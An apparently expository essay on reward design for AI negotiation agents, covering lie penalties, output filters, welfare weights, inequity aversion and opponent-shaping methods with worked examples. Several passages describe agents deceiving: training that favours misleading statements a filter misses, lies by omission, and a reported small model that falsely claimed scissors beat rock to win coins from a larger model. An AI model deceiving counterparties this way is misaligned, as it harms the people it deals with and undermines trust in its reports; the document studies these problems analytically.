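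Models also have to be trained to follow written rules. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidelines and that it is exploring new training methods to help the models learn them.

### Three ways to build the rule in

A developer can train the agent on honest negotiations, but selecting them requires a record of what each speaker knew or intended. Simulated markets have part of this record because the designer assigned each side's price limit, so a program can discard any dialogue in which a seller with a $40 limit claims one of $80. Transcripts of human negotiations rarely include this information. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting new dialogues, some of them by having a hidden person operate what participants believe is an AI. An experimenter could then note the operator's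 real limit. Kim and colleagues would keep some of the bluffs, however, because their aim was to teach an agent which lies are permissible.

An agent trained on honest dialogues may still say false things. "Similar ones sell for $60" may be true in the sample dialogue and false when the agent repeats it about something else. Later training on the principal's result can also weaken what the agent learned by imitation, as happened to the selectivity of Bergemann and colleagues' models. Honesty might weaken in the same way.

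Another option is to have software check each draft message against the agent's records before the counterparty receives it, and block or send back any draft that contradicts them. Liu and colleagues' simulator already had a program at this point, though it was there to remove the buyer's private reasoning. A filter can easily compare $80 with $40, but it probably needs another language model to recognise that "I'd be losing money at that price" is also a claim about the seller's limit.

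The filter leaves the agent's goal unchanged, as this view intends. But if the developer keeps training on the principal's result with the filter in place, any wording that passes the filter and improves the price earns a higher reward. Training will then tend to favour misleading statements that the filter misses.

The remaining option is to penalise lies during training. The score becomes

R − kL

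where R is the principal's result, L is the number of lies that a judge finds, and k is the penalty for each. In GRPO, a large enough penalty moves a dishonest dialogue below the average for its group, and training then makes its wording less likely. The right size for k depends on how much a lie earns and how often the judge misses one.

Kim and colleagues propose a high penalty for unethical lies, which requires a judge that can recognise an invitation to trust. They also write that the agent should always tell the truth when the assurance of trust falls below a threshold. This looks like a slip because, on their account, lies do the most damage when trust is high.

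The judge also needs the seller's reservation price, because without it a judge can't distinguish a bluff from a true final offer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their judge both reservation prices along with the dialogue. If a judge penalises true final offers by mistake, the agent will learn not to make them, which will hurt its principal.

### What an honest agent can still do

An agent that is forbidden to lie can still withhold facts. Suppose a seller's records show that a dishwasher leaks, and the buyer never asks. If the seller's agent doesn't mention the leak, neither a filter that blocks false statements nor a judge that penalises lies will catch the omission. Lawyers have much the same freedom. Under the commentary in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, they must be truthful but generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opposing party.

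An example from the State Bar of Arizona shows how uncomfortable this can be. A lawyer for an injured client learns from a new prognosis that the client won't need expensive future care, while the other side's lawyer plainly still believes the client will. An ABA ethics opinion bars the first lawyer from making false statements about those costs, but it is unclear whether the lawyer may stay silent.

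A developer could add a duty to disclose, but someone would have to decide which facts matter enough to be disclosed. A leak matters to almost every buyer, while a scratch on the back matters only to some. Deciding this requires a view of the buyer's interests, so the rule loses some of its advantage, which was that it could be checked without one.

An agent can also mislead with true statements. If it mentions the one item that sold for $95 and leaves out the ten that sold for $60, a filter that checks each sentence against the sales records will pass the message. The standard for lawyers in the commentary published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes is stricter, and treats partly true but misleading statements as misrepresentations when they are equivalent to false ones. To enforce that standard on an agent, a judge would need to see all eleven sales and have some idea of what the buyer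 would infer from hearing about one. Training on honest dialogues can reduce the problem only if whoever chooses them removes dialogues that mislead by leaving facts out as well as those that contain lies.

Changes of mind are harder to classify. Suppose a seller's agent says it won't go below $80, then accepts $65 two messages later. Its statement was a lie if it already planned to accept less, but not if the buyer's reply persuaded it to change its position. Even a message that matched the agent's plan when it was sent can mislead later. Cicero, whose messages Meta tied to its planned moves, has the same problem. Forcing the agent to keep every such statement would solve this, but the principal would lose some acceptable deals.

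A record of the agent's plans would help if it were accurate, but it isn't obvious what a language model's intention is. Kim and colleagues avoid this question by drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on animal signals. Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if the sender systematically spreads misinformation and benefits at the receiver's expense, whether or not the sender has intentions. For negotiation, this suggests checking how often an agent accepts less than the minimum it has just announced. If it usually does, the announcements are misleading even if no single dialogue proves a lie. The developer can run this check across thousands of negotiations, but a buyer who has met the agent only once cannot.

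## The view that the other side's outcome belongs in the reward

An agent can follow every honesty rule and still sell the $40 item for $95 to a buyer who values it at $100. The buyer's small gain has no effect on the agent's training. Supporters of a prosocial reward want to change the agent's goal by also counting the counterparty's result in its reward.

### Why the counterparty's gain should count

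Suppose a buyer's agent negotiates the price down from $70 to $55. The buyer gains $15 and the seller loses $15. The seller's loss is as real as the buyer's gain, but a reward based only on the buyer's outcome leaves it out, much as a factory's accounts can leave out the harm its smoke does to the neighbours.

An honesty rule prevents only some of these losses. A seller can also lose money because it is inexperienced, in a hurry or represented by a weaker model. A reward that includes the seller's gain accounts for all of these cases, including ones nobody thought to write a rule about. Anthropic's guidance for Claude leaves open how much third parties' interests should count, but the formula for a prosocial reward must give those interests a specific weight.

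Someone who thinks a price is just a transfer between two parties who can both say no won't accept this argument. But hard bargaining also prevents some deals, and then neither side gains. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, rewarding each role only for its own side's outcome, the model closed fewer deals with itself than the untrained model did, and joint welfare fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

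Selfish agents can also miss a better deal even when neither would have to give anything up to reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study games in which players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone is worse off. Suppose a buyer and a seller can each reveal which contract terms matter most to them. If both do, they find a useful trade and gain $40 each. A party that keeps quiet gains $30 whatever the other does, and a party that reveals its priorities alone gains only $10.

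An agent that counts only its own side's gains should reveal its priorities if it thinks the other agent is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. At that probability, revealing earns 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 10 = $30 on average, the same as keeping quiet. If the agent counts both sides' gains equally, the threshold falls to one-third. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that when either player cares more about the other's payoff, learning leads to cooperation from a wider range of starting beliefs. Making only one of the two agents prosocial can therefore be enough for cooperation, which also benefits that agent's own principal.

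That is a good argument for counting the counterparty's gain when there are concessions to trade. It doesn't apply to haggling over a price, where any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that more concern for the other side may be counterproductive in games that don't have this structure.

### A weight on the counterparty's gain

The simplest prosocial reward is a weighted sum:

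R = x + αy

Here x is the principal's gain over no deal, y is the counterparty's, and α is the welfare weight. At α = 0 the reward is an own-side reward, and at α = 1 it is the sum of the two gains, or joint welfare. A negative α would reward the agent for harming the counterparty.

Researchers write this formula in different ways, so the same number can mean different things. Peysakhovich and Lerer use (1 − a)x + ay, where a = 0.5 weights both sides equally, as α = 1 does in the formula above. They mostly keep a at or below 0.5, because the agent then sacrifices its own side's gain only if the total rises. Hao and colleagues use α for the weight on the agent's private payoff, so a higher α in their formula means a more selfish agent.

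The four sample dialogues from the explanation of GRPO show what a weight does in training. Under the own-side reward, the $80 deal scored below the group's average, so training discouraged it. At α = 0.5, the deals at $80, $70 and $55 score 40, 45 and 52.5, and the failed talks score 0. The average is about 34, so training now encourages all three deals. The weight makes failure worse relative to a deal, but the $55 deal is still the best for the agent and gets the most encouragement.

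The same thing happens when both sides choose between open dealing and hard bargaining. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrow an idea from social psychology here. People in a game respond to an "effective matrix", which is the table of payoffs after they have adjusted it for how much they care about each other. With α = 0.5 for both agents, the earlier table of average gains becomes:

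| Rewards (buyer's agent, seller's agent) | Seller deals openly | Seller bargains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer deals openly | 45, 45 | 37.5, 52.5 |
| Buyer bargains hard | 52.5, 37.5 | 30, 30 |

The buyer's agent now does better by dealing openly with a hard bargainer, since its reward is 37.5 instead of 30. Both sides bargaining hard is no longer a stable outcome, and the failed talks disappear. But the agent still does better by bargaining hard with an open seller, since its reward is 52.5 instead of 45. The stable outcomes are the two in which one side bargains hard and the other deals openly. Together the parties gain $60 instead of $40, but the open side gets only $15, less than the $20 it got when both bargained hard.

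### Concern as an angle

Psychologists had a similar measure long before anyone trained language agents. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) describes social value orientation (SVO) as the magnitude of the concern people have for others. Its geometric form comes from *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games* (Griesinger and Livingston, 1973), which puts a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis, the other person's on the vertical axis, and the possible allocations on a circle around the origin. A person's SVO is the angle θ between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the allocation that person prefers. Because the angle is continuous, researchers could measure concern for others by degree instead of sorting people into personality types.

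Someone with angle θ picks the allocation that maximises x cos θ + y sin θ. Dividing by cos θ gives x + y tan θ, which is the weighted sum again, with

α = tan θ

An angle of 0° corresponds to α = 0, about 26.6° to α = 0.5, and 45° to α = 1. No finite α can express 90°, where only the other person's outcome counts. Researchers also describe such angles to language models in prompts. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found that more prosocial profiles generally made models cooperate for longer, but the models' own measured orientations varied with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

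McKee and colleagues use the angle differently. They measure the angle of the result that the agent actually obtained, θ(R) = arctan(y/x), and penalise the agent for missing a target:

U = x − w |θ_target − θ(R)|

The weight w sets the penalty for each degree of deviation from the target angle. In groups of more than two, y is the average reward of the others. For the buyer of the $100 item, a price of $55 gives an angle of arctan(15/45), or about 18°, while $70 gives exactly 45°. With a target of 45° and a penalty of $1 per degree, the $55 deal scores about 18 and the $70 deal scores 30. The agent therefore prefers the even split, whereas a weighted sum at the same angle would not give it that preference.

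The angle doesn't measure the size of the gains. A deal that gives each side $3 has the same 45° angle as one that gives each side $30, so only the x term gives the larger deal a higher score. Failed talks have no angle because both gains are zero, so the designer has to choose a score for them separately.

### Rewards that depend on how even the split is

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. For two parties their formula is

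R = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0)

The e term applies when the agent's side has gained less than the other, and the g term applies when it has gained more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) turned the formula into a training reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* and described the two terms as simple models of envy and guilt. Their agents collected rewards at different times, so the researchers had to smooth the rewards over time before comparing them. Comparing gains is simpler in a negotiation because both sides receive them when they reach a deal.

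Fehr and Schmidt assume that the guilt weight g is below 1 and no larger than the envy weight e. At g = 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person, because giving it away costs them $1 but narrows the gap by $2, which reduces their guilt by 0.5 × $2 = $1.

Envy can make an agent reject a deal that benefits its principal. Suppose a seller makes a final offer of $85 for the $100 item, and the buyer's agent has an envy weight of 0.75. Accepting would score 15 − 0.75 × 30 = −7.5, which is worse than the zero for no deal, so the agent turns down a $15 gain for its principal. A developer who wants to protect the counterparty can leave envy out. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) uses a one-sided penalty of this kind. In its game, an agent chooses between a safe payoff and a lottery for itself and a partner, and the guilt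 penalty applies only when the agent picks the lottery and the partner's result falls below the lottery's average.

Another candidate is the Nash product, R = xy, which works like a welfare weight that changes with the split. For small price changes, a dollar to the counterparty counts as much as x/y dollars to the principal. At $55, where the buyer gains $45 and the seller $15, a dollar to the seller counts three times as much as a dollar to the buyer. At $70 the two count equally, and at $85 the seller's dollar counts a third as much as the buyer's.

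A designer who uses the product of the two sides' gains as the reward also has to give a poor score to any deal in which either party loses. If the seller's cost is $70, the buyer's value is $50 and they trade at $60, both lose $10, but (−10) × (−10) = 100, so multiplication alone would reward the agent for a deal that hurts both sides.

The last formula, R = min(x, y), counts only the smaller of the two parties' gains. The four sample dialogues then score 20, 30, 15 and 0, an average of about 16. Training would make the buyer's agent more likely to pay $70 or $80 and less likely to get the price down to $55, so the buyer would have reason to doubt that the agent is working for them.

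### When the buyer knows the seller's cost

The differences between these rewards matter most when one side has all the bargaining power. Suppose the buyer values the item at $100, knows the seller's cost is $40, and makes a single final offer. The seller accepts any offer of $40 or more. The table gives the reward the buyer's agent would earn at four prices.

| Reward | $40 | $55 | $70 | $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
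| Own gain only | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 45 | 37.5 |
| Plain sum, α = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Inequity aversion, g = 0.6 and e = 0.75 | 24 | 27 | 30 | −7.5 |
| Target angle of 45°, $1 per degree | 15 | 18.4 | 30 | −11.6 |
| Nash product | 0 | 675 | 900 | 675 |
| Smaller gain | 0 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

With a weighted sum, each extra dollar on the price lowers the agent's reward by $1 and adds back α dollars for the other side's gain. For any α below 1, even 0.99, the agent loses by paying more, so it offers $40 and takes the whole surplus, as a completely selfish agent would.

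At α = 1 every price scores 60, so the agent has no reason to prefer $40 to $100 and wouldn't bargain for its principal. This resembles the "lazy agent problem", which is why, according to Hughes and colleagues, simply optimising a group's total reward works badly. Above α = 1 the agent would rather pay more, and the formula doesn't stop it from exceeding its principal's limit of $100.

Under inequity aversion, the buyer's agent offers $40 if g is below one half and $70, an even split, if g is above it. Each extra dollar on the price costs the agent $1 and narrows the gap between the two sides' gains by $2, which is worth 2g, so raising the offer increases the agent's reward only when g is above one half. Fehr and Schmidt prove the same threshold for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. The target-angle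 reward has a similar threshold, at about 67 cents per degree.

A weight that works in one setting can therefore be useless in another. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results in five-player games with a guilt weight of only 0.05. In this example, the same weight would leave the buyer's offer at $40.

In the ultimatum game experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, about 71% of offers gave the other player between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Proposers offer this much partly out of caution, because responders often reject low offers. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an envy weight of 0.75 rejects anything below 30% of the surplus. A seller with that weight would refuse any price below $58, so even a selfish buyer would have to pay at least that much to get a deal.

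A weighted sum can also reward an agent for crossing either party's limit. Suppose a seller's agent with α = 0.5 could talk a weak buyer into paying $105. The seller gains $65 and the buyer loses $5, so the agent scores 62.5, compared with 60 at a price of $100. The weight can also work against the agent's own principal. A buyer's agent with α = 0.5 scores higher by paying $105 than by walking away, because −5 + 0.5 × 65 = 27.5, compared with 0 for no deal. A developer who uses a weighted sum therefore needs separate penalties for crossing either limit, whereas the Nash product and the smaller gain are both already negative at $105.

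### When the buyer has to guess

Now suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer again makes one final offer, p. The seller accepts if its cost is no more than p, which happens with probability p/100.

The buyer gains 100 − p when the seller accepts, so its expected gain is p(100 − p)/100. A seller who accepts has an average cost of p/2 and so an average gain of p/2. Multiplied by the chance of acceptance, that is an expected gain of p²/200. The agent therefore maximises

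p(100 − p)/100 + αp²/200

The slope of this expression is zero where 100 − 2p + αp = 0, so the best offer is

p = 100 / (2 − α)

| α | Offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 0.5 | $66.67 | 67% | $22.22 | $22.22 | $44.44 |
| 1 | $100.00 | 100% | $0.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The selfish agent offers $50 and loses every deal with a seller whose cost is between $50 and $100, although all of those deals were worth making. At α = 0.5, the agent offers more and closes a third of them. The buyer's expected gain falls by $2.78 and the seller's rises by $9.72.

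At α = 0.1, the buyer gives up even less, about 7 cents, and the seller gains about $1.35. Near the selfish optimum, a slightly higher offer costs the buyer very little because the extra deals nearly make up for the higher price. But going from α = 0.5 to α = 1 costs the buyer its entire remaining $22.22, and few people would send an agent to buy something on those terms.

Using the Nash product or the smaller of the two sides' gains as the reward, averaged over the possible costs, also leads to an offer of $66.67. For the Nash product, this requires multiplying the gains within each negotiation before averaging, because multiplying the two sides' average gains gives $75. Inequity aversion with a guilt weight of 0.6 gives about $62 without an envy term and about $55 with an envy weight of 0.75, because the envy term penalises deals with low-cost sellers who gain more than the buyer.

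A welfare weight below 1 therefore helps when a greedy agent would lose deals. It does nothing for a seller whose cost the agent already knows, because no further deals can be saved and only the split of the money remains to be settled.

As agents get better at working out what the other side will accept, a welfare weight will protect the counterparty less. A selfish buyer's agent that can narrow the seller's cost to between $35 and $45 already offers $45, which every such seller accepts. An agent with a welfare weight of α = 0.9 makes the same offer. Preventing one-sided deals, and not only failed ones, requires a reward that depends on how the gains are split.

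### What a lie still earns

Suppose a false claim would move the price by $10 in the principal's favour. The principal gains $10 and the counterparty loses $10, so the agent's reward rises by

10 − 10α = 10(1 − α)

The lie is worth $5 to the agent at α = 0.5 and $1 at α = 0.9. It stops being profitable only when α reaches 1.

Making the lie less valuable may not change training. Common versions of GRPO divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If every dialogue in a group ends in a deal and only the price differs, a welfare weight shrinks the distances and the spread by the same factor, so the lie gets as much credit as before. Miceli-Barone and colleagues replace the scores with ranks within the group. As long as the deals stay inside both parties' limits, any α below 1 leaves those ranks unchanged, even if some of the talks fail, so adding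 a welfare weight to their method would have no effect on haggling over a price.

Setting α = 1 removes the incentive for the $10 lie, but it also means the agent's reward no longer depends on what its principal pays. A lie that saves a deal can still raise the reward. If a buyer is about to walk away from the $100 item and a false claim brings the buyer back, joint welfare rises from zero to $60.

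The Nash product removes the motive to lie in some cases. A buyer's agent that is about to pay $70 would lower its score if it lied to get the price down to $60. But if it is about to pay $85, a lie that brings the price down to $75 raises the product from 675 to 875. The agent would have a reason to lie whenever its principal was getting the smaller share.

A separate penalty for lying deals with the problem more directly, and a welfare weight is a poor substitute for it. But the weight makes the penalty easier to set, because a smaller one is enough. If a judge catches half of all lies, the penalty for each detected lie must exceed $20 to make the $10 lie unprofitable under an own-side reward, but only $10 at α = 0.5.

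### Gains that people can misreport

Outside a simulator, an agent whose reward includes the counterparty's gain often has to rely on the counterparty's own report of that gain. Fehr and Schmidt note that in all the experiments they consider, the players knew how each choice would affect everyone's payoff. Real negotiators seldom know this, so the evidence that people care about equal splits comes from unusually favourable conditions.

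A welfare weight can give the other side a reason to exaggerate its costs. Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on $85 for the $40 item, and the buyer's agent can still insist on delivery this week, which is worth $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. An agent with α = 0.5 insists, because 15 − 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 is positive. If the seller claims that delivery would cost $35 and the agent believes it, the agent gives way, because 15 − 0.5 × 35 = −2.5. The lie saves the seller $5 and costs the buyer $15. A selfish agent would insist in both cases, since the seller would still seem to make $10 on the deal.

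Developers can partly address this by training the agent against sellers that exaggerate and computing the reward from the sellers' true costs. Giving up delivery then changes the reward by −15 + 0.5 × 5 = −12.5, so training discourages the agent from believing the false claim. Liu and colleagues' pleading seller would be a useful opponent here. The agent should learn how far to trust such claims, at least from sellers like the ones in training, but real sellers can change their claims once they find out what works.

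The agent can also avoid relying on the seller's claims. In the unknown-cost case, the agent with α = 0.5 offers $66.67 without asking the seller anything, so the seller has no chance to exaggerate. But the agent then doesn't learn what the seller actually needs.

The principal may misreport too. If the buyer tells its agent that the item is worth v dollars, the agent's best offer is v/(2 − α). A buyer who values the item at $100 can tell an agent with α = 0.5 that it is worth $75, and the agent will offer 75/1.5 = $50, the same as a selfish agent that knew the true value. A customer who understands the formula can therefore cancel the concern for the counterparty that a developer built into the agent by misstating the item's value.

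Economists usually try to solve such problems with payments that make honesty profitable. Hao and colleagues describe adding a transfer to each agent's payoff, chosen so that truthful behaviour is the best response and the transfers sum to zero on average. A marketplace that handles thousands of trades could perhaps run this scheme, but two strangers negotiating over a sofa have nobody to collect and pay the transfers.

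Miceli-Barone and colleagues also cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 result, which limits what any scheme can achieve when both sides have private limits. Without an outside subsidy, no set of rules can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes ahead if people must also be willing to take part and to report their limits truthfully. Some loss from misreporting is therefore unavoidable, whatever reward the developer chooses.

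### Whether two people's gains can be added

A weighted sum treats the buyer's gain and the seller's gain as amounts of the same thing. Even when both are in dollars, equal gains can differ in importance, since $30 may buy a week's food for one seller and make little difference to another. The problem is worse in contracts with many terms, where each side's gain may be a score in points and there is no obvious way to convert one side's points into the other's.

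The outcome can depend on the choice of scale. With α = 0.6, doubling the scale for the seller's gain has the same effect as raising α to 1.2. When the buyer knows the seller's cost, this raises its agent's offer from $40 to $100, even though the buyer, the seller and the item are the same. The smaller-gain reward also depends on scale. If each dollar of the seller's gain counts as two, the gains are equal at a price of $60 instead of $70.

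The Nash product avoids this problem. Doubling the seller's scale doubles the product at every price, so $70 remains the best. Miceli-Barone and colleagues list this scale invariance among the properties that define Nash's solution. The others are that it treats the parties symmetrically, leaves no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off, and doesn't change when unchosen options are removed.

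But this independence from scale is a drawback for anyone who values the counterparty's gain for its effect on the counterparty's welfare. Suppose the first few dollars matter most to a poor seller, so that the value of its gain grows with the square root of the money. The Nash product is then largest at a price of $60, so the seller's need reduces its gain from $30 to $20.

Supporters of prosocial rewards can reply that an own-side reward also involves a comparison, because it gives a seller's dollar zero weight. That weight is hard to defend as an estimate of the dollar's value. Someone who sees the agent as a representative would answer that the weight is zero because of the agent's job, not because of any judgment about the seller. The comparability objection therefore has more force against particular formulas than against counting the other side at all.

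Choosing the size of the weight is still a problem for any formula that has one. Mehta and Shah observe that researchers usually set it by hand. They tried to estimate a guilt weight from an experiment in which 40 people rated their happiness after choices that affected a partner. The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt and with a far larger weight. A developer who chooses α = 0.5 over α = 0.2 can't yet justify the number with a measurement, so they have to defend it on moral or commercial grounds.

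## The view that cooperation should depend on how the other side behaves

An agent with a fixed welfare weight gives every counterparty the same consideration, including one that takes advantage of the agent. Suppose the buyer and seller of the $100 item trade once a week for ten weeks, with the average gains from the earlier table. Each gains $30 a week if both deal openly and $20 if both bargain hard. If only one bargains hard, that one gains $45 and the other gains $15. Over the ten weeks, each earns $300 if both always deal openly. A buyer who always deals openly with a seller who always bargains hard earns $150, while the seller earns $450. If the buyer always bargains hard too, each earns $200.

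Supporters of conditional cooperation want an agent that cooperates with counterparties that do the same and stops when one exploits it. They think selfish agents will end up at $200 and unconditionally kind ones will invite exploitation. A conditionally cooperative agent can still serve only its principal's interests, because steady cooperation earns the principal more than a feud does in a long relationship.

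### Tit-for-tat and agents that learn

The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which the agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. Robert Axelrod made it famous through his work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the choice between open and hard bargaining. A buyer who plays tit-for-tat against the hard-bargaining seller earns less than the seller only in the first week, for a total of 15 + 9 × 20 = $195. The seller earns 45 + 9 × 20 = $225, less than the $300 it would have earned by dealing openly.

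This works only if the relationship lasts. Over two weeks, the seller earns $65 by bargaining hard and $60 by dealing openly. Over three weeks, bargaining hard earns $85 and dealing openly earns $90. A seller who knows which week is the last can also bargain hard that week, since the buyer will have no later chance to respond.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked whether agents would discover such a strategy by themselves. In their version of the game, each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. When the game repeats forever, there are infinitely many equilibria, including tit-for-tat and constant defection, so theory alone doesn't determine which one learning agents will reach.

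Pairs of ordinary learning agents mostly reached the bad outcome, averaging −1.98 per round over 50 training runs. These agents were naive learners, meaning that each treated the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues made the same simplification when they trained their buyer.

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, drops that assumption. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one learning step and picks the behaviour that will serve it best after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' adjustable settings and V₁ for the first agent's expected result, it maximises

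V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on what the first agent does, the agent can steer it. Training that takes account of this influence is called opponent shaping. Two LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. A LOLA agent that met a naive learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent took more of the improvement.

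Weaknesses in LOLA kept it out of practical use. In its basic form, an agent needs to read its opponent's internal settings. In a coin-collecting game where taking coins of one's own colour is a sign of cooperation, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60% when agents had to infer those settings. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a revised method, describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape a naive opponent and need not adapt to being shaped itself. The computation LOLA requires also grows with the square of the number of settings, which makes it unworkable for language models with billions of settings.

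### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, got a similar effect with much less computation by adding one term to the ordinary training update.

The ordinary update relies on the agent's advantage, which measures how much better things went for the agent after an action than they do on average in that situation. GRPO's comparison of each dialogue with its group's average is one way to estimate it, and training favours actions with a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round *t*, written A(t), with

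A(t) + βγ · H(t) · B(t)

B(t) is the counterparty's advantage in the same round. H(t) is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with the previous round's multiplied by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on, so that older rounds count less. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is slightly below 1.

The reasoning behind the term is entirely self-interested:

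1. The counterparty did something in an earlier round that left the agent better off than usual.
2. The agent would like the counterparty to do it again.
3. The counterparty repeats whatever tends to pay it well, so the agent should make sure that the earlier behaviour pays.
4. The agent can do that now, by acting in a way that benefits the counterparty.

If the earlier round left the agent worse off, the same steps tell it to make the counterparty's behaviour costly.

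The weekly trades show how the sign changes. In week three the seller deals openly, and the buyer's agent tries open dealing in half of its practice games and hard bargaining in the other half. Leaving later weeks aside, open dealing earns each side $30, while the average across the practice games is $37.50 for the buyer and $22.50 for the seller. In units of $10, the buyer's advantage is therefore −0.75 for open dealing and the seller's is +0.75, and both signs are reversed for hard bargaining.

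Suppose the first two weeks each went better than average for the buyer, with advantages of +1. With γ = 0.9, H is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With β = 1, the extra term for open dealing is 0.9 × 1.71 × 0.75, or about 1.15. If both weeks had gone worse than average, with advantages of −1, H would be −1.71 and the extra term would be about −1.15.

| First two weeks | Total for dealing openly | Total for bargaining hard |
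|---|---|---|
| Buyer did well | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| No history | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Buyer did badly | −1.90 | +1.90 |

When there is no history, training pushes the buyer's agent towards hard bargaining, as an own-side reward would. After two good weeks, training pushes the agent towards open dealing. After two bad weeks, it pushes the agent towards hard bargaining more strongly than an own-side reward would.

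The product βγH acts like a welfare weight that changes with events. In this example, it is about 1.5 after good treatment and −1.5 after bad treatment. When the weight is negative, the method trains the agent to punish the other side as well as to stop cooperating. An objection to this would also apply to tit-for-tat, since the threat of punishment makes exploitation unprofitable.

In the example, if β is below about 0.65, the total for open dealing is negative even after two good weeks. If β is very large, an agent can raise the product by making its own advantages negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Researchers ran into this problem when they applied the method to language models.

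The history term also differs slightly from what the view calls for, because it records how well the agent has done, not who was responsible. If the buyer's agent had two bad weeks because of its own clumsy offers, H would be negative and training would turn the agent against an innocent seller. The problem could be worse with several counterparties. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two agents that adds a similar product for each of the others but uses the same history in all of them, so one seller's bad behaviour would lower the weight on every seller.

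Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes when the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but constant hard bargaining by both sides is also an equilibrium, and the term won't move agents that have fully settled into it.

### Three games for language models

The most complete test with language models is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, which Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues released in November 2025 and later revised. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

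The simplest game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both see all the values. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for more than there is, the items are divided in proportion to their requests. Each player does best in a single round by asking for everything, but their combined score is highest if each item goes to whoever values it more.

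Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message to the other and can lie about its hand. Then both state how many coins they want. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so each player learns whether the other lied.

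If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins a round and averages 27.5 points. If they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins, each averages 50, because the player who holds the winning hand changes from round to round.

Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a multi-agent version of GRPO, rewarding each player for its own points. All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became less cooperative during training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents generally told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, so a rule against lying would have changed little.

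The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to gain points at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept widening. In some rounds it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The larger model was running at low reasoning effort and worked through the arithmetic without checking the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had the same result. A stronger model, or the same one at higher reasoning effort, might have noticed the trick.

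The plain-sum reward, which gives each agent the sum of both players' points, solved one problem but created another. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent's training | Opponent's training | Agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | Summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
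| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two agents trained on summed rewards came close to the maximum when they played each other. When one of them played a greedy agent, its average fell by 32 points, although the greedy agent earned barely more than it would have by cooperating. Duque and colleagues had seen the same weakness in small networks playing an earlier version of the splitting game. Their agents trained on summed rewards kept cooperating with opponents that exploited them and never learned to retaliate.

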